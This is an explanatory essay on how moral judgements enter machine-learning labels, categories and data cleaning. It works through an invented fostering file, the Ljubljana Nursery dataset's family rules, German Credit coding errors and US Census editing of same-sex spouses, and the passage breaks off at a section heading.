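# Contested moral judgements in training data: why one dataset can look correct to one community and wrong to another

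## How moral judgements enter a dataset

Many automated decision systems, such as those that rank applications for public services or filter online comments, use machine learning. A computer program derives the decision rules from past cases, called the training data, so developers don't have to write them by hand. Each case has features, the recorded properties used as input (an applicant's age, income or marital status), and a label, the answer the program should reproduce (accept or reject, offensive or harmless). Training starts from a formula with adjustable numbers. For each case, the program computes an answer, compares it with the label, and changes the numbers slightly to shrink the difference. It goes through the whole collection many times. The finished formula is the model, which can produce an answer for a case that has no label.

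Some labels record an event, such as whether a borrower repaid a loan. Others record the judgement of an annotator, a person who examined the case and decided how to label it. These judgements include moral ones, and people who reject them will see mistakes in records that others consider correct.

Developers call the labels they treat as correct the ground truth. To test a model, they hold back some labelled cases, run the model on them and calculate its accuracy, which is the share of its answers that match the labels. Despite the term "ground truth", this calculation doesn't check whether the labels themselves are right. Suppose two offices label the same 1,000 held-back cases and disagree about 120 of them, all involving households with an unmarried couple. A model that perfectly reproduces the first office's labels scores 100 per cent against those and 88 per cent against the second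 office's. If the model were trained on the second office's labels instead, the scores could swap, so neither score can be used to tell which office judged better.

### One household on file

Take an invented fostering agency that wants a model to sort new applicants by whether they offer a stable home. It has several thousand old files, each with a social worker's verdict. One file concerns Mara, who is 36 and lives with her daughter Ida, aged 6, and her partner Jon. Mara and Jon have lived together for four years and have never married. Ida's father lives across town and has her at weekends. Mara earns €1,800 a month. After a clerk has typed in her form and an analyst has prepared the data, her row looks like this:

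| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Marital status | Single |
| Adults in the home | 1 |
| Age of child | 16 |
| Applicant's income, last month | €3,600 |
| Family type | Broken |
| Stable home (label) | No |

Moral judgements can enter a dataset through its categories, which are chosen before any data is collected. One form offered four options for marital status: single, married, divorced and widowed. Mara ticked "single" because no other option was closer, so the column didn't record her four years with Jon. For family type, the clerk could choose only "intact" or "broken". Categories like these determine which differences between households a model can detect.

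Moral judgements also enter through the choice of features. The agency records marital status but not how long the adults have lived together, who gets up when the child is ill, or whether a grandmother lives in the same street. Whoever designed the form, or an earlier form it was copied from, decided that marriage belongs in an assessment of a home and that these other things do not. Recording marital status does not by itself make the model penalise anyone for it. If the social workers' verdicts had nothing to do with marriage, training would tend to push the weight on marital status towards zero. If the verdicts do follow marriage, deleting the column may not remove the influence of marriage, because the model can use a proxy, a feature that correlates with the missing one, such as whether the adults share a surname.

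Moral judgement is easiest to see in a dataset's labels. A social worker who met a prospective foster family and wrote "no" was probably both predicting whether a child would still be living there in two years and applying an ideal of what a home should be. The dataset records only the "no", so a model trained to reproduce that label also reproduces the mix of prediction and ideal behind it.

Moral judgements are easier to overlook when they enter through data cleaning. Mara had in fact written "2" for the number of adults. The analyst, looking for contradictions, applied a rule that a single applicant's home has one adult, and the software changed the 2 to a 1. Analysts need such rules because real forms contain errors, such as ages of 200 or children older than their parents. But whether an entry looks contradictory depends on what the analyst expects, and this rule assumed that a second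 adult joins a home by marriage. Rules about blanks can remove families entirely. If a form has one box for the mother and one for the father, a couple of two mothers leaves a box empty, and an analyst who discards every row with an empty box removes them before anyone has judged them.

### Errors of fact, of measurement and by a standard

Ida's recorded age is an error of fact. The clerk typed 16 instead of 6, which can be checked against her birth certificate. Even people who disagree about everything else in the file will accept the correction.

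Every figure behind the income entry, by contrast, is right. The agency adds up the wages that reached the applicant's account in the month before she applied, and two of Mara's monthly payments fell inside that month. The total of €3,600 is twice her monthly income. This is an error of measurement, because the entry correctly records the wages she received but is a poor measure of her monthly income. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) cites a real case of this mistake, from a Human Rights Watch investigation of Universal Credit, the British benefits system. Universal Credit totalled claimants' wages over a rolling month, so a £1,000 payment on 30 March and another on 29 April could count as a monthly wage of £2,000. People with awkward pay dates lost benefits the rules entitled them to.

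The entry "broken" can be wrong only for someone who accepts a particular normative standard, meaning a rule or ideal about how things ought to be. The clerk chose correctly according to a reader who thinks a whole family is a child living with its two married parents, but not according to one who thinks a family is whole when its members look after one another. These readers can agree on every address, date and payment and still disagree about the entry. Philosophical accounts of moral disagreement differ on whether one of them must be mistaken, and auditing the file can't settle that question.

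The "1" under adults is a factual error, as a visit to the flat would show, but a norm about marriage produced it. Even someone who wants to correct only factual errors has to find entries like this, and they are hard to find because the cleaning rule has made them consistent with the rest of the row.

### Words that describe and rank

Philosophers call words that both describe and evaluate, such as "cruel" and "generous", thick terms. "Intact", "broken" and "incomplete" are also thick terms when applied to families. They describe something that can be checked, roughly whether a child lives with both parents, but they also rank the household by likening it to an object that is whole or damaged. "Incomplete" sounds the most administrative of the three, and a system for ranking nursery applications in Ljubljana used it as one of its family categories.

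Some annotators cannot honestly fill in a yes/no column for a thick term. If asked whether Mara's family is broken, an annotator who rejects the ranking cannot write "yes" without accepting the insult, but by writing "no" they would seem to claim that Ida's parents live together. Either answer records a view in the dataset that the annotator does not hold.

An analyst can try to separate the description in a term like "broken home" from the evaluation by recording only that "the child's parents live at different addresses" and leaving the evaluation to somebody else. Philosophers dispute whether this is always possible, because the evaluation may help determine where the term applies. Many people who would speak of a divorced mother's "broken home" would hesitate to say it of a widow's, though in both the child lives with one parent, and the difference is at least partly a view about blame.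 Replacing the term with the address therefore changes which rows count as well as the tone. For most purposes this is an improvement, because anyone can check the new column, but people who use the model may still read it as meaning "broken home".

### Biased by which standard?

People who object to a model like the agency's usually call it biased. Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, use the word in an older, more neutral sense, to mean deviation from a standard. Each standard, whether statistical, legal, moral or of some other kind, has its own kind of bias, and the same thing can deviate from one standard while meeting another. In their example, women made up 7.8 per cent of aerospace engineers and 97 per cent of speech and language pathologists. Both figures differ from the share of women in the population, so both professions show a statistical bias.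 The percentages alone can't establish whether either shows a moral bias, because that depends on how jobs ought to be distributed and why the gap exists.

Suppose that foster placements with unmarried couples end early somewhat more often in the agency's area, and that a model uses marital status to predict which placements will end early. If its forecasts match the observed frequencies, it has no statistical bias. If the law allows agencies to consider marriage, it has no legal bias either. Someone who believes that only a couple's conduct should count against them will still consider the model morally biased and, by that standard, will be right. Removing marital status and its proxies would resolve the moral objection, but the forecasts would no longer match the observed frequencies, so the model would become statistically biased.

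Danks and London think developers cannot avoid this choice through engineering. When a feature carries information that it morally ought not to carry, no system can be unbiased by every standard at once. They also do not assume that statistical standards should take priority. A model that allocates health care will help shape the future population, so its developers might deliberately train it on data that resemble the population they want rather than the current one.

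The drawback of this usage is that "biased" is no longer an accusation. A critic has to name the standard and then argue that deviating from it matters, and a developer could use that extra step to dismiss complaints. Danks and London insist that biases are not all equal and that some are deeply objectionable, but they don't rank the standards. Gender might correlate with an unobservable trait that affects job performance and that an employer could use without moral objection if it were observable. Danks and London deliberately leave open whether a model may use gender as a proxy in that case. An agency that used marriage as a proxy for a couple's commitment would face the same question.

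### Measuring a contested concept

Jacobs and Wallach start a step earlier, with how an entry comes to stand for a concept at all. Much of what decision systems deal in, such as socioeconomic status or the risk that a defendant will reoffend, is invisible. Social scientists call such an abstraction a construct, and they infer it from things they can observe by way of explicit assumptions, a measurement model. Height makes an easy first case. If *h* is a person's true height, then the *n*-th reading is

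ĥₙ = h + εₙ

where εₙ is the error in that reading. If the errors scatter evenly around zero, the average of many readings approaches *h*. If they do not, more readings will not help. On dating websites both men and women overstate their height, but men do it more often and by more, so averaging self-reports gives a figure that is too high, and more so for men.

Mara's income fits this scheme well enough, because she has a true monthly income and averaging her deposits over a year would come close to it. Family type does not fit, because there is no agreed true value *h* to estimate. If a hundred clerks judged whether her family is intact, their average answer would approximate the opinion of clerks in general. Jacobs and Wallach call a concept "essentially contested" when it has several understandings, some of them in conflict. Their main example is fairness, and they also include race and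 gender. People understand race and gender differently across cultures and periods, so even a column headed "gender" is a measurement made under one understanding of the word. They do not discuss "family", but it seems to qualify.

An analyst can use this distinction to separate disputes about measurement from disputes about values. Two people may agree that a complete family is one in which two adults share the care of a child, but disagree about whether a common address or a common bank account captures that better. Data can help with that dispute. If they have different ideas of a complete family, their dispute is about values, and Jacobs and Wallach object to conducting it in mathematics, where the people it affects cannot easily join in. Their best-known case is COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants in US courts for risk of reoffending. Critics showed that it wrongly rated Black defendants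 high-risk more often than white ones. Its maker replied that a high-risk score meant the same probability of reoffending in both groups. When reoffending rates differ between groups, a system like this cannot satisfy both requirements, so choosing one is a value judgement.

In some traditions, no measure of a concept can be validated until people agree on what the concept means. Jacobs and Wallach find this impractical, since people still want to measure contested things, and ask instead that whoever builds a measure state which understanding it follows. The agency could do this in one line: "intact means that the child lives with both parents, who are married." The definition would then be clear, but using the column might still do harm, so they also count the consequences of using a measure among the tests of its validity. Jacobs (2021), in *Measurement as governance in and for responsible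 AI*, goes further and treats measurement as a hidden form of governance, in which decisions about who belongs in which category pass as technical steps. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) extends Jacobs and Wallach's framework from tables of data about people to language models that act as judges in evaluations.

### How far communities differ

How often this causes trouble depends on how much people's ideals of family life differ. Views on divorce differ widely. Pew Research Center's *Americans especially likely to view fellow citizens as morally bad* (2026) covers 25 countries, where the share of adults who called divorce morally unacceptable in 2025 ranged from 4 per cent in Sweden to 65 per cent in India. The share was 23 per cent in the United States, 30 in Kenya, 45 in Indonesia and 55 in Nigeria. Only India and Nigeria had a majority against divorce. Views can also change quickly.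 Between 2013 and 2025, disapproval fell from 59 to 30 per cent in Kenya and rose from 53 to 65 per cent in India, so labels that matched a country's views a decade ago may not match them now.

Moral judgements also differ within a country. Pew Research Center's *What Do Americans Consider Immoral?* (2026) reports that 33 per cent of Republicans and 13 per cent of Democrats think divorce is wrong, counting those who lean towards each party.

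People also differ on whether a matter is a moral one at all. In Pew Research Center's *Spring 2025 Global Attitudes Survey* (2026), respondents could answer "not a moral issue". On homosexuality, 67 per cent of Swedes chose "morally acceptable" and 27 per cent chose "not a moral issue". Among Americans, 23 per cent chose "morally acceptable", 37 per cent chose "not a moral issue", and 39 per cent called it wrong. A dataset with only the labels "right" and "wrong" would have no label for more than a third of the American answers.

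The best recent comparison of attitudes toward single and same-sex parents is European. *Attitudes toward child well-being in diverse families across Europe* (Solaz, Poortman and colleagues, 2025) uses answers given by 6,586 people in 11 countries in 2022. Respondents said whether growing up in each of six kinds of family is better or worse for children than growing up with both parents. Overall, about 55 per cent thought children do at least as well with a lone mother. About two in three people took that view of lone parents in Iceland and France, while about one in three did in Slovenia. The share who took that view of same-sex parents ranged from 43 per cent in the Czech Republic to 87 per cent in Iceland.

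These answers do not fall on a single scale from traditional to liberal. Solaz and colleagues found that people with more education were somewhat more favourable to same-sex parents and less favourable to lone parents. The answers also mix moral judgement with factual belief, because how children fare is partly a factual matter. Research that Solaz and colleagues cite finds no difference in outcomes between children of same-sex and different-sex parents, and somewhat worse outcomes on average in single-parent families and stepfamilies. Yet around three in ten respondents thought children were worse off with lesbian parents. Some of these respondents may be misinformed and could change their minds, while others may be expressing a moral view in the only form the question allowed.

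Views on families and same-sex relationships also vary between countries and over time. AuSSA Insights' *Single Parent and Same-Sex Couple Families* (2024) reports that in 2022, 59 per cent of Australians thought a single mother can bring up a child as well as a married couple can, and 56 per cent thought a single father can. Twenty years earlier, 31 per cent thought a single parent could. Ipsos' *Pride Survey 2025* (2025) found 74 per cent support for equal adoption rights for same-sex couples in Germany and 25 per cent in Türkiye. Ipsos' *LGBT+ Pride Report 2026* (2026) found 80 per cent support for same-sex marriage in the Netherlands and 16 per cent in Türkiye. The online sample in Türkiye leans towards urban, educated and better-off people, so it may well overstate acceptance there.

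Cohabitation is harder to compare. It is not among Pew's nine behaviours, and neither family survey names it. The Australian questions, taken from the International Social Survey Programme's 2021 questionnaire *Family and Changing Gender Roles V*, compare single parents with "a married couple". The European study's standard is a child's two biological parents, or a man and a woman who have adopted, with no mention of marriage. An unmarried couple raising their own child therefore meets the European standard but not the Australian one. In the nearest American figures, from a 2026 Gallup poll reported in Newswav's *America grows more socially conservative*, 65 per cent found sex between unmarried people morally acceptable, and 58 per cent, down from 67, found having a baby outside marriage acceptable.

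Gaps of this size carry over into labels, and the usual way of combining labels, which is to keep the majority answer, widens them. Suppose annotators must mark whether a child in a one-adult household is worse off, which is how Mara's cleaned record would look to them. If two-thirds of the population see no disadvantage, as in Iceland, the majority of three randomly drawn annotators will say "no worse" about 74 per cent of the time. If only a third see none, as in Slovenia, the figure is about 26 per cent. With 25 annotators, the figures become about 96 and 4 per cent. Hiring more annotators makes each label reflect local opinion more reliably, but it also makes the two datasets differ more.

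## Ranking nursery applications in Ljubljana

In the 1980s a nursery school in Ljubljana, then part of Yugoslavia, had room for about 300 of the 600 children who applied each year. Young families filled the district's new housing, and in most of them both parents worked. Olave, Rajkovič and Bohanec (1989), in *An application for admission in public school systems*, describe an acceptance committee that kept changing its criteria, used application forms that didn't collect the information it needed, and couldn't clearly explain to parents who asked why their child had been rejected.

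The school authorities appointed 13 experts from different disciplines to find a better method. The experts wrote rules that turned eight facts about a family into a priority for a nursery place. Those rules later became Nursery, a dataset that researchers still use to test machine-learning programs. One of the eight facts is the form of the family, and its first possible value is "complete". Because the rules are public, anyone can look up each judgement about families and calculate what a different judgement would change.

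### From eight answers to a priority

The experts started with about 30 attributes. They dropped those that barely affected the result and those they couldn't establish reliably, which left the parents' occupation, the child's nursery, the form of the family, the number of children, housing, finances, social conditions and health. Most answers came from the parents, and some from institutions such as the Centre for Social Affairs.

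DECMAK, a program built to help people turn their judgement into if-then rules, combined the answers in steps. The first branch rated family structure from the form of the family and the number of children, then combined that rating with housing and finances to rate the family's circumstances. A second branch combined occupation with the child's nursery, and a third combined social conditions with health. A final table used the results of the three branches to place each child in one of five classes: not recommended, recommended, very much recommended, priority and special priority. Within each class, a weighted average of all the values put the children in order, and the committee discussed the cases near the cut-off.

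In this system, bad housing, money trouble or family problems can move a child up the list but never down. The exception is health, where one of the three possible values rules the child out regardless of the rest of the form.

Marko Bohanec and Blaž Zupan donated the dataset to a public archive in 1997. Biolab's *Nursery dataset* (1997), a page from a Ljubljana research group, gives all five rule tables and explains that the 12,960 rows "completely cover the attribute space". The rows are every possible combination of answers (3 × 5 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 12,960), each with the class that the rules assign to it, rather than records of children. A quarter of the rows are foster families because the question about family type had four options, and a third are "not recommended" because one of the three health values always leads there. The real forms contained unreliable answers and some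 blanks, but the dataset has no blanks because applicants didn't fill it in.

A program trained on these rows is given the eight answers and the final class but none of the steps between them. Biolab reports that a program called HINT reconstructed the experts' whole model from the examples. But a perfect score on Nursery means only that a program has reproduced the experts' values, including their values about families, not that the children who most needed a place got one.

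### What "incomplete" does to an application

This is the rule table for family structure, in which a more critical value gives a stronger claim to a place:

| Form of the family | 1 child | 2 children | 3 children | More |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | Less critical | Critical | Very critical | Very critical |
| Completed | Critical | Critical | Very critical | Very critical |
| Incomplete | Critical | Very critical | Very critical | Very critical |
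| Foster | Very critical | Very critical | Very critical | Very critical |

If a "complete" family has one child and the most favourable answer to every other question, its structure is less critical, its circumstances are "convenient", and the final table returns "recommend". Changing only "complete" to "incomplete" makes the structure critical and the circumstances "inconvenient", which raises the family's priority to "very_recom" (very much recommended), even though "incomplete" is a stigmatising word.

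Olave and colleagues never define "complete". They specify what counts as problematic social conditions, including "neurotic reactions of parents", but they only name the four forms of family. A complete family presumably has two parents, and a completed family may be one that a step-parent has joined. Nothing in the chapter confirms either guess or explains which category an unmarried couple belongs in.

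Mara's household, from the invented fostering agency, could fit three categories. It is incomplete if completeness requires marriage, completed if Jon counts as a replacement for Ida's father, and complete if two adults sharing a home are enough. With one child, "completed" and "incomplete" have the same effect, so the household's place on the list could depend on whether the clerk considers an unmarried couple complete. Two clerks could disagree about that without either misreading the form.

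### If every family counted as complete

Suppose a community decides that the form of a family shouldn't affect a child's priority, and treats every family as the experts treated complete ones. The published tables are enough to work out the consequences. For each row, replace the form with "complete", run the rules again and compare the two classes. The number of rows that change is:

| Form of the family | 1 child | 2 children | 3 or more | Total |
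|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed | 102 | 0 | 0 | 102 |
| Incomplete | 102 | 114 | 0 | 216 |
| Foster | 216 | 114 | 0 | 330 |

In total, 648 of the 12,960 rows change (exactly 5 per cent), and the child's priority falls in every one. It falls from special priority to priority in 492 rows, from priority to very much recommended in 150, and from very much recommended to recommended in six.

A model that perfectly reproduces the experts' labels is therefore 95 per cent accurate by the second standard. All the disagreements fall in the 3,240 rows where the family is not classed as complete, has fewer than three children, and the health rule does not exclude the child. The two standards disagree about one in five of these rows. A developer who saw only the overall accuracy might put the missing 5 per cent down to noise.

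The 5 per cent is a share of combinations of answers, so the effect on real applicants in Ljubljana could have been larger or smaller, depending on how common each combination was. Olave and colleagues print nine lines from a list of applicants. Four are for children from incomplete families, and all four would stay in the same class if their families counted as complete. One of the four is an only child whose family has critical housing and poor finances. Counting that family as complete improves its circumstances from "critical" to "inconvenient", but the final table gives "priority" for both, because of the parents' occupation and the child's nursery. The child could still drop in the ranking within that class, because the weighted average also includes the form of the family, and even a small drop could mean that a child near the cut-off loses their place.

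### Need, equal treatment and wording

Someone who thinks places should go where the need is greatest can defend the experts' labels. A single parent has to keep a job and may have nobody at home to share the care. None of the other seven features records whether a second adult lives in the home, so a system that ignores the form of the family will miss this need. On this view, treating every family as complete introduces 648 errors.

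A supporter of the needs-based view could also criticise the experts' table. It gives a lone parent of three no more credit than a couple with three children, because both are at the top of the scale. Family structure is also only a rough guide to how much help a parent has with child care. A lone mother whose mother lives upstairs gets the extra priority, while a married woman whose husband works abroad most of the year may not. These are measurement errors, which a better question on the form could reduce.

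Someone who believes that a public service should treat all kinds of family alike will think the experts got the same 648 labels wrong. Two families may have the same jobs, income, housing and health, yet one child gets a place and the other doesn't because of how the adults are related to the children. The couple who lose out have done nothing to deserve a weaker claim. *Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* (2023) makes a related argument about money, using nursery admission as an example. It holds that the effect of a family's finances on the recommendation should stay below a set threshold. It allows some effect because a family with money might be able to pay for a nanny.

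But a supporter of equal treatment still needs a further argument to decide which level of priority every family should get. The community could instead give every family the priority of a foster family. By the same tables, this would change 672 rows, all upwards. Both policies ignore the form of the family, yet they differ from each other on 1,320 rows, about twice the number on which either differs from the experts. This is because family structure interacts with housing and finances, so the chosen level affects how much those count.

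Part of the dispute between these views is factual. A survey could measure how much help with child care lone parents, step-families and couples in the district have. If they all had the same amount, the needs-based case for using family form would fail. If the amounts differed greatly, supporters of equal treatment would have to decide whether they still objected to using family form, which the survey couldn't settle.

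A third objection is to the word "incomplete" itself, and even someone who accepts every label could raise it. Like "broken", it is a thick term, one that evaluates as well as describes, and a lone mother might welcome the nursery place but dislike the description. An auditor who checked only whether lone parents were losing places would find nothing wrong, because the rules favour them. The list showed children's names beside the codes for their answers, and Olave and colleagues count it as an advantage that parents could compare their own child's position with the others. This openness made decisions easier to check, but it may also have let neighbours see whose family was "incomplete" and whose home was "problematic".

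The experts may have used the administrative language of their time, and some of the harshness may come from translation. The dataset also describes some parents' occupations as "pretentious", which probably meant "demanding". If the category meant "one adult in the home", renaming it that would change none of the 12,960 labels.

The new name would also make no difference to many programs. *Learning from the Kernel and the Range Space* (2018), for instance, converted all of Nursery's categories into numbers before training. Newer methods do use the words. *From Prompts to Trees* (Qiu, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives a language model the names of the features, without any rows of data, and asks it to write classification rules from its general knowledge. A program arranges those rules into a decision tree using a small number of labelled examples. The language model then reviews each branch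 and can replace the branch's answer if it is confident enough. When Qiu and colleagues hid the feature names and task descriptions of two other datasets, on diabetes and spam, the accuracy of the language models they tested fell sharply. A language model that took "incomplete" as a mark against a family might write the experts' rule backwards, and the labelled examples might not be enough to correct it.

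### Who could change the rules

Olave and colleagues end their chapter by discussing "normativity", meaning how far the results depend on the norms for running such a project. They list the choice of experts, the roles of the team leader and consultants, the relations between the experts, the committee and the authorities, and the approval of the criteria and rules. They call the choice of experts perhaps the authorities' most important decision.

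Olave and colleagues think the experts should supply the method, the committee should make a recommendation and the authorities should decide. They say the experts should avoid "at all costs" the temptation to decide for the authorities. In the pilot project, however, one member of the acceptance committee was a specialist in decision theory who went on to chair the expert team, and they say this contributed greatly to its success. They also found that 13 people with different backgrounds struggled to agree, and suggest a team of five or seven next time. The dataset has one label for each combination of answers and does not record those disagreements.

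The committee could change the decision rules and the weighted average, but not the eight attributes, their categories or the application form. Olave and colleagues say these were fixed because they were the common language in which people compared applications. This is a good reason, because if one school recorded "incomplete" families and another recorded the number of adults, nobody could rank their applicants together, and a parent who asked for an explanation would get one in terms that only that school used.

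The restriction affects the three views unequally. A committee that believed in equal treatment could have edited the family-structure table so that all four forms had the same effect. A committee that put need first could have given lone parents more. A committee that objected to "incomplete", or wanted to separate unmarried couples from lone parents, could do nothing until someone revised the form. Olave and colleagues write that the structure of the tree of attributes "will determine the outcome", so the decision-makers have to approve it before the work proceeds. They give the applicants' parents no role in that approval and describe the committee only as a mixed group of non-professionals. Parents may have sat on it, but the committee couldn't alter the categories either.

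The evidence that parents accepted the system is thin. Olave and colleagues say that parents accepted the decisions, citing "a simple survey" of those whose children got a place and those whose children didn't. They also say that the children who most needed a place got one, based on interviews with "some chosen families". They don't report how many families took part, how they chose them, what they asked, or whether parents of rejected children answered differently from the others, which is the comparison that matters most here. They report that complaints were rare and conflicts with parents became less common, but give no figures for either. They had also helped to build the system they were assessing.

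Even a good survey of this kind would have measured something narrower than agreement with the values in the rules. The parents were used to a committee whose criteria shifted and whose decisions nobody could explain. They could welcome a consistent procedure, and accept its decision on their own child, without having any view on whether a lone parent's family is incomplete. A parent who disliked the word "incomplete" had little reason to complain if it had helped their child get in. The administrative benefits are easier to believe. The committee's work fell from four or five days to one or two, and its members could finally give reasons for a rejection.

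### What later users no longer see

UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Nursery* (1997), the page where most people would download the data, names the categories without defining them. It states that the data came from a decision model and links to the rule tables on another site. Its table of variables mistakenly lists the health feature's three values for the final class, which has five. The 1989 chapter is also inconsistent. Seven of the nine children on its sample list have the health code 1, which its key translates as "acceptance is not recommended", yet all seven rank in the top three classes. The list fits the rules only if 1 means "recommended".

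Later users have altered the data further, often for sensible technical reasons. Only two of the 12,960 rows have the label "recommend", and both are complete families with one child. *Learning from the Kernel and the Range Space*, which lists Nursery under "Real-World Data", merges these rows into "very_recom" because two are too few for its tests. This gives the complete and incomplete families in the worked case above the same label. Zhou and Sesia (2024), in *Conformal Classification with Equalized Coverage for Adaptively Selected Groups*, delete the two rows.

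Zhou and Sesia use Nursery to study fairness. Their method gives a set of possible labels for each case instead of a single answer, and aims for the set to contain the recorded label at least 90 per cent of the time, both overall and within groups for which a model performs badly. To create such a group, they add random noise to the labels of families with one type of parental occupation. Family form is not among the five features they mark as possibly sensitive. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Conformal Classification via Learning Representation-Based Groups*, also corrupt some labels but treat every feature except housing as sensitive, including family form. Neither choice bears on the dispute about families, because fairness here means that the sets contain the recorded label equally reliably for each group, whatever the labels imply about incomplete families.

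*Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (Fabris, Messina and colleagues, 2022) uses the term "documentation debt" for the problems that build up when background information is missing. The paper reviews more than 200 datasets used in fairness research and distinguishes opacity, where a dataset lacks good documentation, from sparsity, where the information exists but doesn't reach the people who need it. Nursery has both problems, since the definition of "complete" is missing and readers have to follow a link to find the rule tables. The paper's Nursery entry acknowledges that an expert system produced the labels and that the variables look rather subjectively coded. But it also says that the dataset "encodes applications", which makes the rows sound like families who applied.

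Some researchers have become more selective about the data they use. *TabArena* (2025), a benchmark for programs that learn from tables, screened 1,053 datasets from earlier studies for realistic prediction tasks that practitioners would care about, and kept 51. Nursery would be hard to defend as such a task, because anyone with the five rule tables can already work out every label.

The German Credit dataset shows how lost context can change who is in a group. It describes 1,000 people who borrowed from a bank in southern Germany between 1973 and 1975, and records whether they repaid their loans properly. One feature combines sex with marital status. In the UCI Machine Learning Repository's original key, each code belongs to one sex, and the second code is for women. The corrected version, UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), explains that the bank used this code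 both for single men and for women who were not single, so nobody can tell a borrower's sex from that code. An analyst who follows the original key will count the single men as women, and an apparent difference between the sexes may partly be a difference in marital status.

The correction has been public since 2019, but researchers still report German Credit results by sex. *First-See-Then-Design* (2026) combines single and divorced or separated men into one group and the corresponding women into another. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) lists "Male" and "Female" as values of a protected variable. Fabris and colleagues found German Credit in 35 of the fairness articles they surveyed, which made it the third most common dataset. They consider any experiment that extracts sex from it "noisy at best". The original key also reverses the codes for foreign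 workers, so fewer than 5 per cent of the borrowers at a German bank appear to be German.

The mistakes in the German Credit key are factual, and a researcher resolved them by consulting older German sources. The same approach might resolve part of the Nursery problem. Olave and colleagues cite a 1985 project report in Slovene that may explain what the experts meant by a complete family, but neither of the web pages that describe the dataset mentions the report.

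## How the US census recorded same-sex spouses

The experts in Ljubljana chose their family categories before any parent filled in a form, whereas the US Census Bureau changed answers afterwards. Two women who considered themselves married could tick an answer that suited them, but the Bureau would then replace it during data cleaning, which it calls "editing". Until 2013, its editing rules treated a woman with a wife as a contradiction.

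In an invented example, Ann and Carol live together and think of themselves as married. Their home is in Ann's name, which makes her the "householder", and the form asks how everyone else is related to her. Ann ticks "husband/wife" for Carol and "female" for both of them. Robert and Susan are a married man and woman in another household. Robert is the householder, and he ticks "husband/wife" for Susan but mistakenly ticks "female" for himself. Apart from the names, both forms describe a female householder with a female spouse. Ann's answers are true as she understands them, but one of Robert's is a factual error.

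### What happened to the two forms

In 1990 the Bureau first offered "unmarried partner" as an answer. Its software accepted two women as unmarried partners but not as spouses. *Counting Same-sex Couples* (O'Connell and Lofquist, 2009) reports that the software usually kept the word "spouse" and changed the partner's sex, so Carol would be recorded as a man. The software chose replacements using age, marital status and the answers of nearby households, so other outcomes were possible. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Technical Note on Same-Sex Unmarried Partner Data From the 1990 and 2000 Censuses* mentions that couples could be recorded as siblings or, if their ages were at least 15 years apart, as parent and child. For Robert and Susan, the usual change correctly produced a different-sex married couple, though probably with the sexes swapped.

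In 2000 the Bureau kept the sexes as reported and changed "husband/wife" to "unmarried partner". The census now correctly showed Ann and Carol as two women, but it also showed Robert and Susan as two unmarried women. About one household in six received a longer form with a question on marital status. *The Measurement of Same-Sex Unmarried Partner Couples in the 2000 U.S. Census* (Black, Gates and colleagues, 2007) explains that the Bureau also replaced "currently married" on that form.

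Of the 594,000 same-sex couples in the published figures for 2000, 253,000 (43 per cent) had reported being spouses. The public data file didn't show which ones, because it held only the final answers. *Editing Unmarried Couples in Census Bureau Data*, by O'Connell and Gooding, notes that the flag for the relationship answer read "Not allocated" in these cases. The Bureau classed the change as a consistency assignment, which didn't count as filling in an answer.

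Later rules treated the two households like this:

| Rule | Ann and Carol | Robert and Susan |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 census | Usually a married man and woman | Usually a married man and woman |
| 2000 census | Unmarried female partners | Unmarried female partners |
| 2010 census | Unmarried in the edited file, with a separate published count of reported spouses | The same |
| Yearly survey from 2013 | Married female couple | Married female couple, unless someone caught the mistake |
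| Yearly survey from 2019, census in 2020 | Married female couple | Conflicting answers that someone has to resolve |

Until 2019, no editing rule could distinguish the households by their answers about sex and relationship. The 1990 rule worked for Robert and Susan, while the 2000 rule was more accurate for Ann and Carol.

### The Bureau's reasons

One reason was the layout of the published tables. *Unbinding the Ties* (1999), by the Bureau's Jason Fields and Charles Clark, gives the example of a table of male householders showing how many children their spouses had borne, which makes sense only if every spouse is a woman. This is the weakest of the Bureau's reasons, since a statistical office can redesign a table. The Bureau also wanted the numbers of husbands and wives to balance.

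The law gave the Bureau a stronger reason to edit the answers. The Defense of Marriage Act of 1996 defined marriage for federal purposes as "only a legal union between one man and one woman". The Bureau is a federal agency, and it supplies figures to other agencies that had to use the same definition. A single definition also meant that it didn't have to edit identical answers differently according to each state's marriage law. But the Act can't explain the 1990 rule, which came six years earlier, and O'Connell and Gooding acknowledge that the Act didn't specify how agencies should collect information on marital status. The Act was still in force when the Bureau published its separate count of reported spouses from the 2010 census.

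The Bureau's third reason was that when the two answers conflicted, the relationship seemed safer to change than the sex, because people rarely get the sex question wrong. In 2000 the Bureau had to fill in a missing or unusable answer to that question for only 0.9 per cent of people. When it interviewed a sample again, answers to the sex question were more consistent than those to any other question.

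"Unmarried partner" was then the nearest remaining category. The short form no longer asked about marital status, and without that answer the software would have turned too many spouses into siblings, parents or children. In its note, the Bureau treats "spouse" as a deliberate answer, partly because it came first in the list and not between two options that someone might have meant to tick. The ages support this, because "biological son or daughter" was the next box down, and if many people had ticked "husband/wife" for a child, the recorded spouses would have been decades apart in age. O'Connell and Feliz (2011), in *Same-sex Couple Household Statistics from the 2010 Census*, found a gap of only a year or two in Texas. Robert did mean to tick "husband/wife", but his answer about sex, which the Bureau trusted, was wrong.

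### The case against overwriting

Critics objected that the Bureau was replacing true answers. The National Gay and Lesbian Task Force estimated that the 1990 census had misallocated 4,350 gay and lesbian couples because they called themselves married, Fox News reported. The Bureau replied that its decision was purely statistical and carried no social message. When California began issuing marriage licences to same-sex couples in 2008, newspapers ran headlines such as "Census Won't Count Gay Marriages". Roll Call (2019) wrote that the Bureau had taken steps "to erase same-sex marriage from its data".

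In 2000 the Bureau could argue that "spouse" couldn't be legally correct for a same-sex partner, because no state allowed same-sex couples to marry. But it didn't ask anyone for a marriage certificate. O'Connell and Lofquist compare long-standing same-sex couples to men and women in common-law marriages, whom the Bureau recorded as married although they had no licence. Ann and Carol could fairly complain that the Bureau rejected their description of themselves when it accepted their neighbours'.

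Massachusetts began to marry same-sex couples in May 2004 and had registered 11,145 such marriages by the end of 2007. At that time, the Census Bureau was still changing these couples' answers to "unmarried partner", although they had described their status correctly under the law of their state.

### What the merged figures hid

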